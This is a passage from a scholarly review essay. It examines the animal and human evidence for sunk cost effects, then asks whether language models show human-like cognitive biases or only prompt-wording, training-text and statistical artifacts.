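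Their own explanation centers on the quit threshold, O − t, which falls by one second for every second of waiting. As the threshold falls, it moves away from the animal's starting willingness, so the animal becomes less likely to quit. Redish and colleagues argue that this builds sunk costs into the model. Willingness can also drift upward without limit, and it can drift further during a longer wait.

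They tested this by changing the threshold. The effect shrank when they fixed the threshold at the original offer. It reversed when they made the threshold rise by one second every second instead of falling, even though long waits still selected for high starting willingness. It disappeared when they fixed the threshold and also capped how far willingness could rise.

The reversal shows that selection at the start is not enough to produce the pattern under every quitting rule. But the altered rules are strange for an animal that wants food. With the threshold fixed at 25 seconds, an animal whose willingness to wait fell to 24 seconds would leave even with only one second left. Redish and colleagues acknowledge that removing information about time spent also removes information about time remaining. Their changes therefore cannot show which of the two matters.

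They then compared the model with animals. For each mouse and rat, they estimated the spread in starting willingness from how sharply the animal switched from accepting offers to skipping them as delays grew longer. They also measured its apparent sunk cost effect and how strongly its chance of completing a wait depended on the initial delay. For the 208 mice, the model could match the size of the sunk cost effect only by getting the dependence on initial delay badly wrong. It got both measures wrong for two groups of rats, 25 in total, that had separate offer and wait zones.

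These results count against the model as a description of how the animals decide. But Ott and colleagues had not claimed that it explained all of their behavior, and their general argument does not depend on the model's particular rules. Any fluctuation in motivation that affects which trials last longest could distort the comparison.

Animals and people often spend time in the offer zone before deciding, and they cannot recover that time, just as they cannot recover time spent waiting. Yet Redish and colleagues report in their reply that extra time in the offer zone did not make subjects more likely to stay later. They conclude that sunk costs begin to accumulate only after the animal commits by entering the wait zone. This finding is a problem for theories in which hunger or time alone increases the value of the reward.

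The difference between the two zones is not much of a problem for Ott and colleagues, who argue that different processes probably govern them and that time spent deciding has no systematic connection with whether the animal later earns the food. Redish and colleagues acknowledge that the model could account for the difference, because its threshold starts to fall only in the wait zone. The result is also a slight problem for a sunk cost explanation, which needs the added assumption that lost time counts only after a commitment.

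In versions of the task with no offer zone, rats showed no sunk cost effect for the first few seconds. Redish and colleagues suggest that the rats were still deciding. But the rats also rarely quit during those seconds, so selection had barely begun, and Ott's account would predict the same delay.

Attention matters too. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish, 2021) found the usual sunk cost effect in 239 people who did WebSurf online. The effect disappeared in another 267 who had to click a button whenever it changed color during the wait. Perhaps these people were not keeping track of the time they had spent. They also quit during only 1.3% of waits, compared with 3.1% in the first group, so selection would distort their results less.

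### What counts as sensitivity to sunk costs

The two sides agree about much of the arithmetic. With 10 seconds left, the model's quit threshold is 10 seconds whatever the original offer was. An animal that accepted a 25-second offer must have been willing to wait more than 25 seconds at the start, at least 15 seconds above the current threshold. An animal that accepted a 15-second offer may have started only just above 15, a margin of about 5 seconds. Two explanations of the larger margin are both true of the model. Redish and colleagues say the threshold has fallen for longer, and Ott and colleagues say only highly motivated animals accepted the long offer.

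They disagree about what to call the result. For Redish and colleagues, sensitivity to sunk costs means that commitment grows with the time spent. A decision process is sensitive if anything it depends on changes with that time, so the model qualifies. For Ott and colleagues, the time spent must itself influence the decision. They write the absence of such an influence as

P(Earn | S, V) = P(Earn | V)

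where S is the time already spent and V is the value that the animal currently places on continuing. Once V is known, S gives no further help in predicting whether the animal will wait for the food. Their model satisfies this condition, although S and V rise together.

Redish and colleagues define the sunk cost effect as a response pattern, and their experiments establish that pattern well in three species and several versions of the task. Saying that animals commit a sunk cost error means that they persist *because of* what they have already spent. That claim requires a definition closer to Ott's, and the Restaurant Row comparison does not establish it.

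Ott and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish a real sunk cost effect from an apparent one. While the animal waits, the experimenter changes the remaining delay at a random moment to a random new value. The new delay is unrelated to the offer the animal accepted, so the experimenter can compare animals that face the same new delay after waiting for different lengths of time. When Ott and colleagues simulated this, their model no longer showed an apparent sunk cost effect. The simulation did show an effect when they added a real one by raising willingness to wait by one second for every second waited. The design works only if the animal values the new offer independently of the old one, so an animal that still remembered the first offer could spoil the test.

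In a conference abstract, Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) went further and argued that humans, rats and mice invest their time as an optimal decision maker would, given the evidence available to them. The objection does not depend on this stronger claim, since the comparison can be unreliable even if animals do sometimes make sunk cost errors. The influence of past effort is also not necessarily harmful. Redish and colleagues give the example of an exhausted marathon runner who starts to doubt that finishing is worthwhile. The effort already made may be useful evidence that it is.

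### Sunk mental effort in people

Selection complicates the human evidence as well. A 1995 study found that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft than to others with equivalent game statistics. According to Ott and colleagues, a later analysis that accounted for hidden factors such as injuries found a much smaller effect.

The evidence is particularly inconsistent for mental effort. Cunha and Caldieraro reported in 2009 that people who had worked harder to choose a product were more likely to keep it when a slightly better one appeared. A. Ross Otto tried to replicate the result directly in a series of experiments published in 2010, but failed. Otto later co-authored a study that did find an effect.

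In that study, *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online to invest effort in imaginary projects. Participants saw how hard the next arithmetic problem would be and the project's chance of success, which was 40%, 50% or 60%. If they accepted, they had to solve the problem. Some projects then ended. Others required a second problem, and participants could continue or abandon the project, giving up any chance of a reward from it. Success depended only on the stated odds, not on whether the answers were right.

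People were more willing to solve a problem for a project they had already worked on than for a new one. The odds of accepting were about 4.5 times higher in the laboratory and about 8 times higher online. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the effect because participants chose between two available options. In the new task, anyone who stopped lost the whole project.

However, the two decisions involved different amounts of future work. At the start of a project, participants did not know whether one problem would be enough, and two-thirds of the projects needed a second. Those who had solved the first problem knew that only one remained. Continuing was therefore more worthwhile than starting, regardless of how they felt about the effort already spent. Everyone who faced a second decision had also already accepted the project, so they may have been more willing to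 work at that moment.

Bogdanov and colleagues reduced the mismatch in future costs by comparing people who had just solved a hard problem with people who had just solved an easier one, when both had one problem left. Overall, the two groups were about equally willing to continue. But when the next problem was hard, people were more willing to accept it if the previous one had also been hard, both in the laboratory and online. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that solving a hard problem may have given people confidence to try another. They also cannot fully separate effort from time, although hard problems took on average only 70 milliseconds longer in the laboratory and 2 milliseconds longer online.

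Selection could contribute here too. The analysis accounted for some people being generally more willing to invest than others, but a person's willingness to take on hard problems can also vary between projects. Anyone who had just solved a hard problem had chosen to take it on, much as a rat waiting out a 25-second delay had first accepted a 25-second offer.

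## The view that a human-like response pattern is enough

Many researchers who test language models for cognitive biases look only at the models' answers. If a model keeps making the errors that people make, including on new problems, they conclude that it has the bias. On this view, a bias is a tendency to err in a particular way, whatever produces that tendency. Good behavioral evidence could then establish that a model has a bias without establishing what causes it.

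### Why behavior might be enough

Psychologists attribute biases to people on the same kind of evidence. Arkes and Blumer, for example, concluded from people's answers and theater attendance that people honor sunk costs, although they could not settle every question about the cause. It would be a double standard to require evidence of the cause for a model but not for a person, unless the same answers are weaker evidence when a model gives them. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) also suggests that human tests may suit language models particularly well if the models' purpose is to produce human-like language.

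The attribution can also let researchers predict which changes to a problem will help. In one problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, because they subtract one number from the other, but the answer is 5 cents. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave new problems of this kind to a version of GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The model usually gave the tempting answer.

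If GPT-3 was falling into the same traps as people, it should have done much better without them. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the "more than" phrase from the price problems, GPT-3 got all of them right. In another type of problem, the trap is a run of matching numbers, as in "If 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, how long do 5 cleaners take to clean 5 rooms?" GPT-3 said 5 hours, but when one number broke the pattern, it got 86% of such problems right. These results fit the attribution, but removing the trap also made the algebra easier in some problems, so a model that was just bad at algebra might have improved too.

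Knowing the bias can suggest a remedy. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), the published version of the study, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski told GPT-3 to use algebra. The share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because the model made more errors of other kinds.

Remedies matter most where errors do the most harm. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which models making clinical recommendations often showed larger biases than practicing doctors.

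Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that whether a remedy works depends on the bias. In three models, prompts meant to reduce bias made the preference for the first option in a list much weaker, but made judgments on problems such as anchoring slightly worse. *CogBias* defines a model's cognitive bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from a correct answer, a definition that requires no human mechanism. But the researchers doubt that behavior alone can distinguish a stable feature of the model's computation from sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, so they also examined the models' internal activity.

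The behavioral view does not imply that a model has feelings or thinks as people do. Hagendorff and colleagues use words such as "intuition" for convenience and say that AI usually works in fundamentally different ways from people. But they also argue that GPT-3's tempting wrong answers must come from something like fast human intuition, because the model had no means of deliberating internally. That argument relies on how the model works as well as on its answers.

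### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the largest GPT-3 model 12 short problems, most of them from well-known psychology experiments. The model got six right, and they classed all 12 answers as human-like. This was a generous standard, since they counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake.

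In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, which is correct. Its answer counted as human-like although most people get the problem wrong. Only six of GPT-3's 12 answers were characteristic human errors, and three of those came from the Cognitive Reflection Test.

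Small changes to the problems produced stranger errors. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order, GPT-3 chose A and K. When told that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, it gave a 20% probability that the cab in an accident was black. They concluded that the 12 problems could not show that GPT-3 would pass as a human subject, partly because its training data probably included similar problems. They then gave GPT-3 Kahneman and Tversky's choices between pairs of gambles, and it showed three of the six human biases, including framing.

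Hagendorff and colleagues wanted problems that the models could not have memorized, so they used 150 new reflection problems and 50 new questions containing a false assumption. Assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote half of the items, and a program generated the rest. The researchers tested ten OpenAI models and 455 people, and separated the tempting wrong answer from all other wrong answers. The results for the reflection problems were:

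| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (curie, a smaller version) | 21% | 15% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| People | 55% | 38% | 7% |

The smaller models often failed to understand the problem. Larger models understood it well enough to give the intuitive but wrong answer, and the ChatGPT models mostly avoided that mistake. One reason is that they usually wrote out their reasoning. But when Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give only a short answer, it still got 88% right.

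The questions with false assumptions gave similar results. Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though it was Noah who took them. The davinci-003 version of GPT-3 missed the false assumption in 72% of such questions. Hagendorff and colleagues counted a miss as a human-like error only if the model could answer a separate question about the fact, which is a useful norm check. They also ask whether overlooking a small slip is always a fault, since people often do so to keep a conversation going.

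Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reached a less favorable conclusion. They gave seven models from several companies 12 reasoning tasks, ten times each, and classed the errors as human-like or not. In every model, most errors were not human-like. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like errors, at 22% of all its responses, but another 44% were wrong in other ways. In one case Google's Bard reasoned correctly that it had to turn over two letters to check a rule, then named only one in its answer.

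The models also gave different answers to the same prompt. For three of the tasks, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi included versions that people find easier, and only one of these generally helped the models. This counts against the models sharing the human bias, although familiarity with the classic versions could have hidden some of the benefit of the easier ones.

### Thirty biases in twenty models

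Twelve tasks are too few to establish a general tendency. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) introduces 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and reports results for 20 models. Each test has two versions that differ only in the feature meant to cause the bias. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager must decide what percentage to allocate to promoting a new service. In the second version, the model is first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

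GPT-4o adapted the tests to 200 management scenarios, and the researchers found flaws in three of the 300 tests they checked by hand. They reversed the order of the options in half the tests.

For most biases, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model chooses 40% in one version and 60% in the other, the score is 20/60, or about 0.33, and it is positive if the answers shift in the direction people's do. Across the models, anchoring averaged 0.39 and framing 0.41. Most other averages were also positive, but two were strongly negative. For example, the models tended to prefer change, whereas people tend to prefer the status quo.

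Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that chose at random. Its scores averaged about zero for every bias, but their average size, ignoring direction, was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the real models. Random choices often differ between the two versions of a test, but in no consistent direction. Changed answers are therefore weak evidence of a bias unless they tend to change in the same direction. The smallest model also had a low average score, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests, so the score is a poor measure of how well it reasons.

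This problem affects *AI Through the Human Lens*, in which Kundu and Goswami (2025) asked three models 230 pairs of questions with positive and negative wording. Another model judged whether the answers in each pair contradicted each other. A model that answered carelessly would often contradict itself, even if it lacked the human tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses.

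### The habit of answering "no"

Researchers can mislabel even a shift in a consistent direction. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) studied omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing when acting would have better results. Its first of four studies gave four models and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did.

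A model could appear to have an omission bias just by always answering "no". If a researcher asked it whether a government should legalize assisted dying, its answer would favor inaction, and the researcher would report an extreme omission bias. If the question were instead whether the government should keep the ban, the same answer would favor action, and the researcher would report the opposite bias. Averaging over both wordings would show no preference for inaction.

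In their second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues counterbalanced the wording in this way. The models still preferred inaction overall, so their omission bias, which was stronger than people's, was not just a by-product of saying "no". Most of them also favored the answer "no", which people did not. Both effects appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

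Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat showed both effects, but the untuned version did not, and neither did one tuned on data from psychology experiments. The effects therefore probably came from training the model to be a good chatbot, not directly from human writing.

A defender of the behavioral view can accept all of this. Researchers identified the habit through better behavioral experiments, without looking inside the models. A response pattern therefore has to persist under changes that should not matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments, so they rejected earlier conclusions about those judgments.

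The habit itself is easy to misidentify. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question states. When Braun turned a choice between two options into a yes/no question in English, all five models answered "no" more often than they had chosen the corresponding option. Braun concluded that the models favored "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

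The counts do not support that conclusion well. In the neutral version, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394. When Braun asked whether it disagreed with that option, a consistent model would have said "no" 2,129 times, but GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times. Braun reports an increase because he compares 1,476 with the 1,265 times GPT-4o had chosen the other option. In this wording, all five models said "no" less often than they had chosen the matching option. They may have tended to disagree, or they may have had trouble with the double negative.

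The largest comparable study of 2026 models concentrates on this one habit. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" endorses it. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

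b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the model's opinion of the action and b its pull toward an answer. Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes the action. Then z is 0.2, a mild approval, and b is −0.6, a strong pull toward "no". An experimenter who asked only the first question would conclude that the model disapproves.

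Huang also swapped the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the wording of the answer and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, appeared almost unbiased at −0.08. With neutral labels, however, it favored the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether the question asked about approving or opposing. In ordinary yes/no questions, an opposing bias toward the word "no" may have hidden this preference.

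The number of trials makes these estimates precise for the dilemmas Huang used, but the main analysis covers only 18 of them. Huang also let most of the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. These answers largely agreed with the models' numerical ratings, so the models had fairly stable opinions that the answer to a single yes/no question could misrepresent.

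### Whether a changing pattern is a disposition

GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 80% of the reflection problems, and ChatGPT-4 gave it to none. A critic may ask how a bias, if it is a standing tendency, can disappear with a product update. Defenders can reply that the two models are different subjects. A student who stops making an error after learning statistics may still have had the tendency before. GPT-3's errors extended to 150 new problems, which is good evidence that GPT-3 had such a tendency.

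This reply limits what researchers can claim. A finding about GPT-3 does not establish a bias in language models generally, and it may not predict how later versions behave. Even a claim about a named version may be too broad, since Huang documents a model whose behavior changed while its name stayed the same.

A model's apparent bias can also depend on whether reasoning is turned on and which language the test uses. Turning on reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's apparent yes/no bias by 0.70, but reasoning does not help equally with every bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a study of eight biases in which two reasoning models were less susceptible to framing than other models but showed no comparable advantage on the other seven. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian,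 in which only ChatGPT showed confirmation bias, and only in Russian.

Defenders of this view can reply that dispositions often depend on conditions. Someone who makes a mistake only when hurried still tends to make it when hurried. This reply works if researchers state the conditions in advance and the tendency then appears in new problems. If they have to add a condition after each surprising result, they are doing the same thing as people who explain chimpanzees' behavior by inventing a new rule for each experiment.

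GPT-3's response to examples is harder to interpret. On the problems with matching numbers, its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two solved examples. A person whose error disappeared so quickly might seem to have misunderstood the question. But the correct answer to these problems repeats the time given in the question, so GPT-3 could have copied that pattern without understanding why it was right. On the price problems, which require a calculation, it needed 30 examples to reach 78% accuracy. The case for a disposition is stronger there because the error was more persistent.

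A change between model versions therefore does not rule out a bias in each version. A reversal caused by a trivial edit to the prompt within one version is stronger evidence against a bias, because it suggests that the researcher has described only the effect of a particular prompt. Jev's framing effect, for example, changed direction in an edited problem with the same structure.

### Whether matching the human average is enough

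Suppose people usually fail the first five problems on a ten-problem test and a model fails the last five. Both score 50%, but a researcher who used the human results to predict the model's errors would be wrong on every problem. The average score also hides differences in the kind of error. In the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents and $3 are both wrong answers for the price of the ball, but only 10 cents is the characteristic mistake.

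Hagendorff and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they counted tempting errors separately from other errors. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer more often than people did, 80% of the time against 55%. But most of its errors were the kind people make, which is better evidence of a shared bias than an equal score would have been.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's results are therefore a serious objection to calling models' biases human-like. Defenders can reply that a model may have a bias but lack the skill to show it, just as poor eyesight hid the rats' ability to learn new problems. A model that cannot do the arithmetic will make random-looking errors whatever its biases. This reply is plausible for the smallest Llama models, which got none of the calculation tasks right with sound reasoning. It is less convincing for GPT-4, the best of the seven models, because only about a fifth of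 its relatively few errors were human-like.

A second reply is that psychologists also rely on averages, though theirs come from many people rather than repeated runs of one model. Researchers can test for a closer match by checking whether the bias grows and shrinks under the same conditions in models and people. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports such a comparison, using tasks that placed different demands on people's attention. GPT-4.1 reproduced the human pattern best and GPT-5 worst, but the evidence that their biases grew or shrank with people's was marginal.

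A comparison can also leave out the most unusual answers. *Just Be Human* (2026) describes an attempt to use cognitive bias tasks to detect models posing as people. On one task, Gemini 3.6 Flash discussed the dilemma instead of answering directly in 90% of initial attempts. The researchers kept sampling until they had 200 direct answers, because otherwise the model would have been too easy to detect. That suited their purpose, but comparing only those 200 answers with the human average would miss the most obvious difference between the model and people.

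Defenders can stop comparing models with people and still use the word "bias". Lehr and colleagues' claims about cognitive dissonance and Barkett and colleagues' claims about sunk costs depend on human comparisons, but a systematic error can be worth predicting and correcting even if no person makes it. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, list biases known only in language models, including the yes/no bias that Cheung and colleagues found. Psychology offers ways to measure such an error but no ready-made explanation for it, and there is less reason to expect that a remedy designed for people will work.

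## The view that training text and prompt wording explain the pattern

Skeptics suspect that apparent human biases in language models have explanations as simple as the one Pfungst found for Clever Hans. A model may give the expected answers because its training text describes the experiment, or because of an incidental detail in the prompt. Researchers may then overestimate the evidence by treating a thousand runs of one model as a thousand subjects.

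### Experiments in the training text

Contamination is the presence of an experiment, or its published results, in a model's training text. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) gives problems like Kahneman and Tversky's as an example of material a model could have memorized. Researchers often cannot check for contamination because some developers do not disclose their training text and the disclosed collections are too large to inspect fully.

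*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), an early attempt to rerun human experiments on language models, changed the details of three of its four studies for this reason. But according to *Machine Psychology* (2023), many other studies gave models published test problems without changing the wording or the order of the tasks.

Models have learned some of the tests psychologists use. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions from memory, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a requested score. Such models could plausibly also produce the expected result of a bias experiment, but these findings do not show that they do so without being asked.

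Rewording a prompt solves only part of the problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which studied a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, found that paraphrasing deals with word-for-word memorization, but that detecting more diffuse memorization requires new material. Changing Arkes and Blumer's airline to a shipping company stops a model from reciting the original answers, but the model may also have learned from many textbooks that people in such stories want to finish what they have paid for.

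GPT-4's results on published experiments fit this explanation. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one condition changes the effect of another. Textbooks usually report the main effect and leave out the interactions, so a model relying on textbooks should reproduce interactions less often. However, interactions are often harder to detect in people too, which could also explain the gap.

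### Small changes in wording

Models' answers can also depend on details irrelevant to the question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) cites research in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) describes a test of whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. GPT-4's accuracy on one version fell from 97.5% to zero when the story put an object on a box instead of in it.

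Framing effects show that people are sensitive to wording, so a model's sensitivity to wording is not by itself evidence against a human-like bias. The skeptics' case depends on wording changes that affect models but that people ignore. Oh and Demberg cite a study in which typos and scrambled letters shifted models' survey answers, although people cope well with such errors.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge which items were more similar. The answers depended on the order of the options, their labels, how the question was framed and whether the prompt asked for a justification. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not remove their preference for particular positions or labels.

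Even a relevant change to a prompt can have unintended effects. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model estimated how likely a customer was to buy a product. When the price rose from $5 to $8, the model also treated competitors' prices and past prices as different. As a result, the estimated chance of a purchase at first rose with the price. This came from how the model filled in facts that the prompt had left open, though it could be mistaken for an irrational attraction to expensive goods. Explaining the experiment to the model produced a more plausible demand curve, but an explanation can also indicate which result the model should produce.

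### Naming the experiment

Bose measured how much difference such information makes. Each experiment had 12 versions, which combined two ways of introducing the task, two kinds of content and three personas:

- In the named versions, the prompt identified the experiment, for example as a replication of Asch's conformity study. In the unnamed versions, it presented the same task as routine work.
- The content was either the textbook task or an invented task with the same structure.
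- The prompt gave the model no persona, an agreeable one that "values group harmony highly" or a disagreeable one that is "comfortable disagreeing with others".

The unnamed versions work as a blind test, and the invented content tests for transfer. Bose ran each version with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items.

In the conformity experiment that Solomon Asch ran on people, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line. Several other people, who are secretly working with the experimenter, first give the same wrong answer. Bose uses a human conformity rate of about 37% for comparison. In the model version, five scripted participants gave the wrong answer before the model replied. The invented version replaced the lines with strings of symbols. The three models conformed at these rates:

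| | gpt-oss-120B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, textbook | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unnamed, invented | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Named, textbook | 83.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Named, invented | 39.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Named, textbook, agreeable persona | 96.7% | 46.2% | 10.0% |
| Named, invented, agreeable persona | 85.8% | 3.8% | 2.2% |

The zeros in the first row are strong evidence that none of these models had a general tendency to follow a unanimous group on an easy task. They are also evidence against a crude version of the contamination explanation, in which the textbook scenario alone triggers the textbook answer. Adding the name of the experiment produced conformity in gpt-oss-120B, much as Hans started tapping when his questioner leaned forward.

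The 83.3% rate is more than twice the human rate, so the model was not simply reproducing the published statistic either. In its conforming answers, it stated the correct line and then said it would follow the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. It seems to have been acting out the experiment's famous result. But naming a conformity experiment in the prompt may also have worked as an instruction to conform.

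Llama 3.3 70B conformed on the textbook task at a substantial rate only when the prompt included the agreeable persona as well as the name. That rate fell from 46.2% to 3.8% on the invented task. Recall of a particular experiment would predict this drop, whereas a persona that simply made the model agree with people should have made it agree about the invented task's symbols too. The comparison is imperfect because the symbol task was harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10% of its items wrong even without a group.

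Under the agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B kept 89% of its conformity on the invented task, which Bose considers consistent with a more general mechanism. However, its conformity rates on both tasks were close to the maximum. Without a persona, the model kept only 47%, so the textbook content affected its conformity.

The framing results are evidence against recall of a specific text. Bose measured the framing effect as the share of answers choosing the certain option under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording, which is about 0.50 for people. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.020 on the unnamed textbook problem and 0.619 on the named one. It scored higher, at 0.787, on a named problem about an invented logistics failure. A model that had only memorized the answers to the original disease problem should have shown a smaller effect on new content.

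A less literal kind of memory could still explain the result. The model may have learned that a framing experiment is supposed to produce different answers to gains and losses, then applied that rule to the new story. The near-zero score on the unnamed problem also doesn't rule out a small framing effect, because the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings, and such a strong preference could hide one.

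The disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect in the named versions, to −0.319 on the textbook problem and −0.456 on the invented one. It eliminated conformity in all three models. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) also found that personality descriptions could strengthen or weaken models' biases. Bose treats these as effects of particular sentences, not of personality, because a description such as "comfortable disagreeing with others" nearly tells the model not to conform.

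Bose tested conformity on three models but everything else only on gpt-oss-120B. The pattern varied even on that model, where naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring and no version produced a sunk cost effect. Bose also used only one scenario for each kind of content, so the larger framing effect on invented content could be specific to the logistics story.

Bose also did not test an incorrect label, such as calling the conformity task a study of anchoring. If gpt-oss-120B still followed the group under that label, the word "conformity" could not be responsible, and describing the task as any psychology experiment might be enough to produce the effect. If it stopped, the name would matter. The model might also start giving answers that suit an anchoring study, which would suggest that it responds to the label rather than recognizing the task.

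### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand subjects

If small changes in wording change the answers, the number of wordings matters more than the number of runs. Suppose a researcher tests a bias with five wordings and runs each 200 times with the supposed cause and 200 times without it. The differences between conditions are 30, 10, 0, −5 and 15 percentage points, an average of 10.

The researcher has only five observations for estimating what would happen with other wordings, one for each wording tested. Their standard error, a measure of uncertainty about the average, is 6.1 points. An average of 10 could therefore easily be due to the choice of wordings, and running each prompt another 10,000 times would not help. Pooling all the runs gives 1,000 answers per condition and a standard error of at most 2.2 points, which makes the effect look beyond doubt, but this smaller figure doesn't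 account for differences between wordings.

Pagliaro (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, separated these two kinds of uncertainty for eleven biases in eight models. Bose reports that prompt wording was the larger source of uncertainty for most of the biases. Many effects that were significant in an analysis of individual trials failed a more conservative test that compared wordings. The conservative test is appropriate for claims about a general bias, though the analysis of individual trials can still support claims about the prompts Pagliaro used.

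Repeated runs of a prompt are independent in that each starts afresh, but they all come from the same trained network, whereas human subjects differ in upbringing, knowledge and mood. Lin cites an attempt to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the effect in which people's separate errors cancel out when averaged. The attempt failed because the models' errors were not independent.

In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) shows that repeating the same prompt can add little evidence. Seven models rated humans and AI systems on qualities such as creativity and trustworthiness. For 71% of the prompts, a model gave the same answer every time, yet the results from different wordings correlated at only 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Tian therefore averaged the 6,784 responses into one value per model and based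 the statistical tests on those seven values.

Near-identical answers can also inflate an effect size. Psychologists often calculate effect size by dividing the difference between the average answers in two conditions by the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. If people's ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.1 points gives an effect size of 0.1, which is tiny. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same shift gives an effect size of 2, which would be very large in a human study.

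In one of Bose's experiments, the lack of variation reversed the apparent bias. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. To test a model for this effect, Bose asked it for a preference and an estimate of how many others would agree, then compared the estimate with the model's answers in other runs. Suppose a model chooses the same option in 80% of runs and estimates that 65% of others would agree. The estimate might be accurate for people, but it is 15 points too low for a population of copies of the model. Bose found underestimates of 3.8 to 18.5 points and attributed them to the method.

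### Refusals and missing answers

Models sometimes decline to answer, and the remaining answers may not be representative. Bose found such refusals in the minimal group experiment, in which people favor members of their own group even when the groups are based on something trivial. When asked to divide points between groups named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, gpt-oss-120B refused 14.4% of the time if the prompt didn't name the experiment and 23.8% if it did. For groups assigned by an explicit coin flip, naming the experiment instead reduced refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. Perhaps the name made it clearer that no real people would suffer discrimination. Either persona reduced refusals to below 5% in every version.

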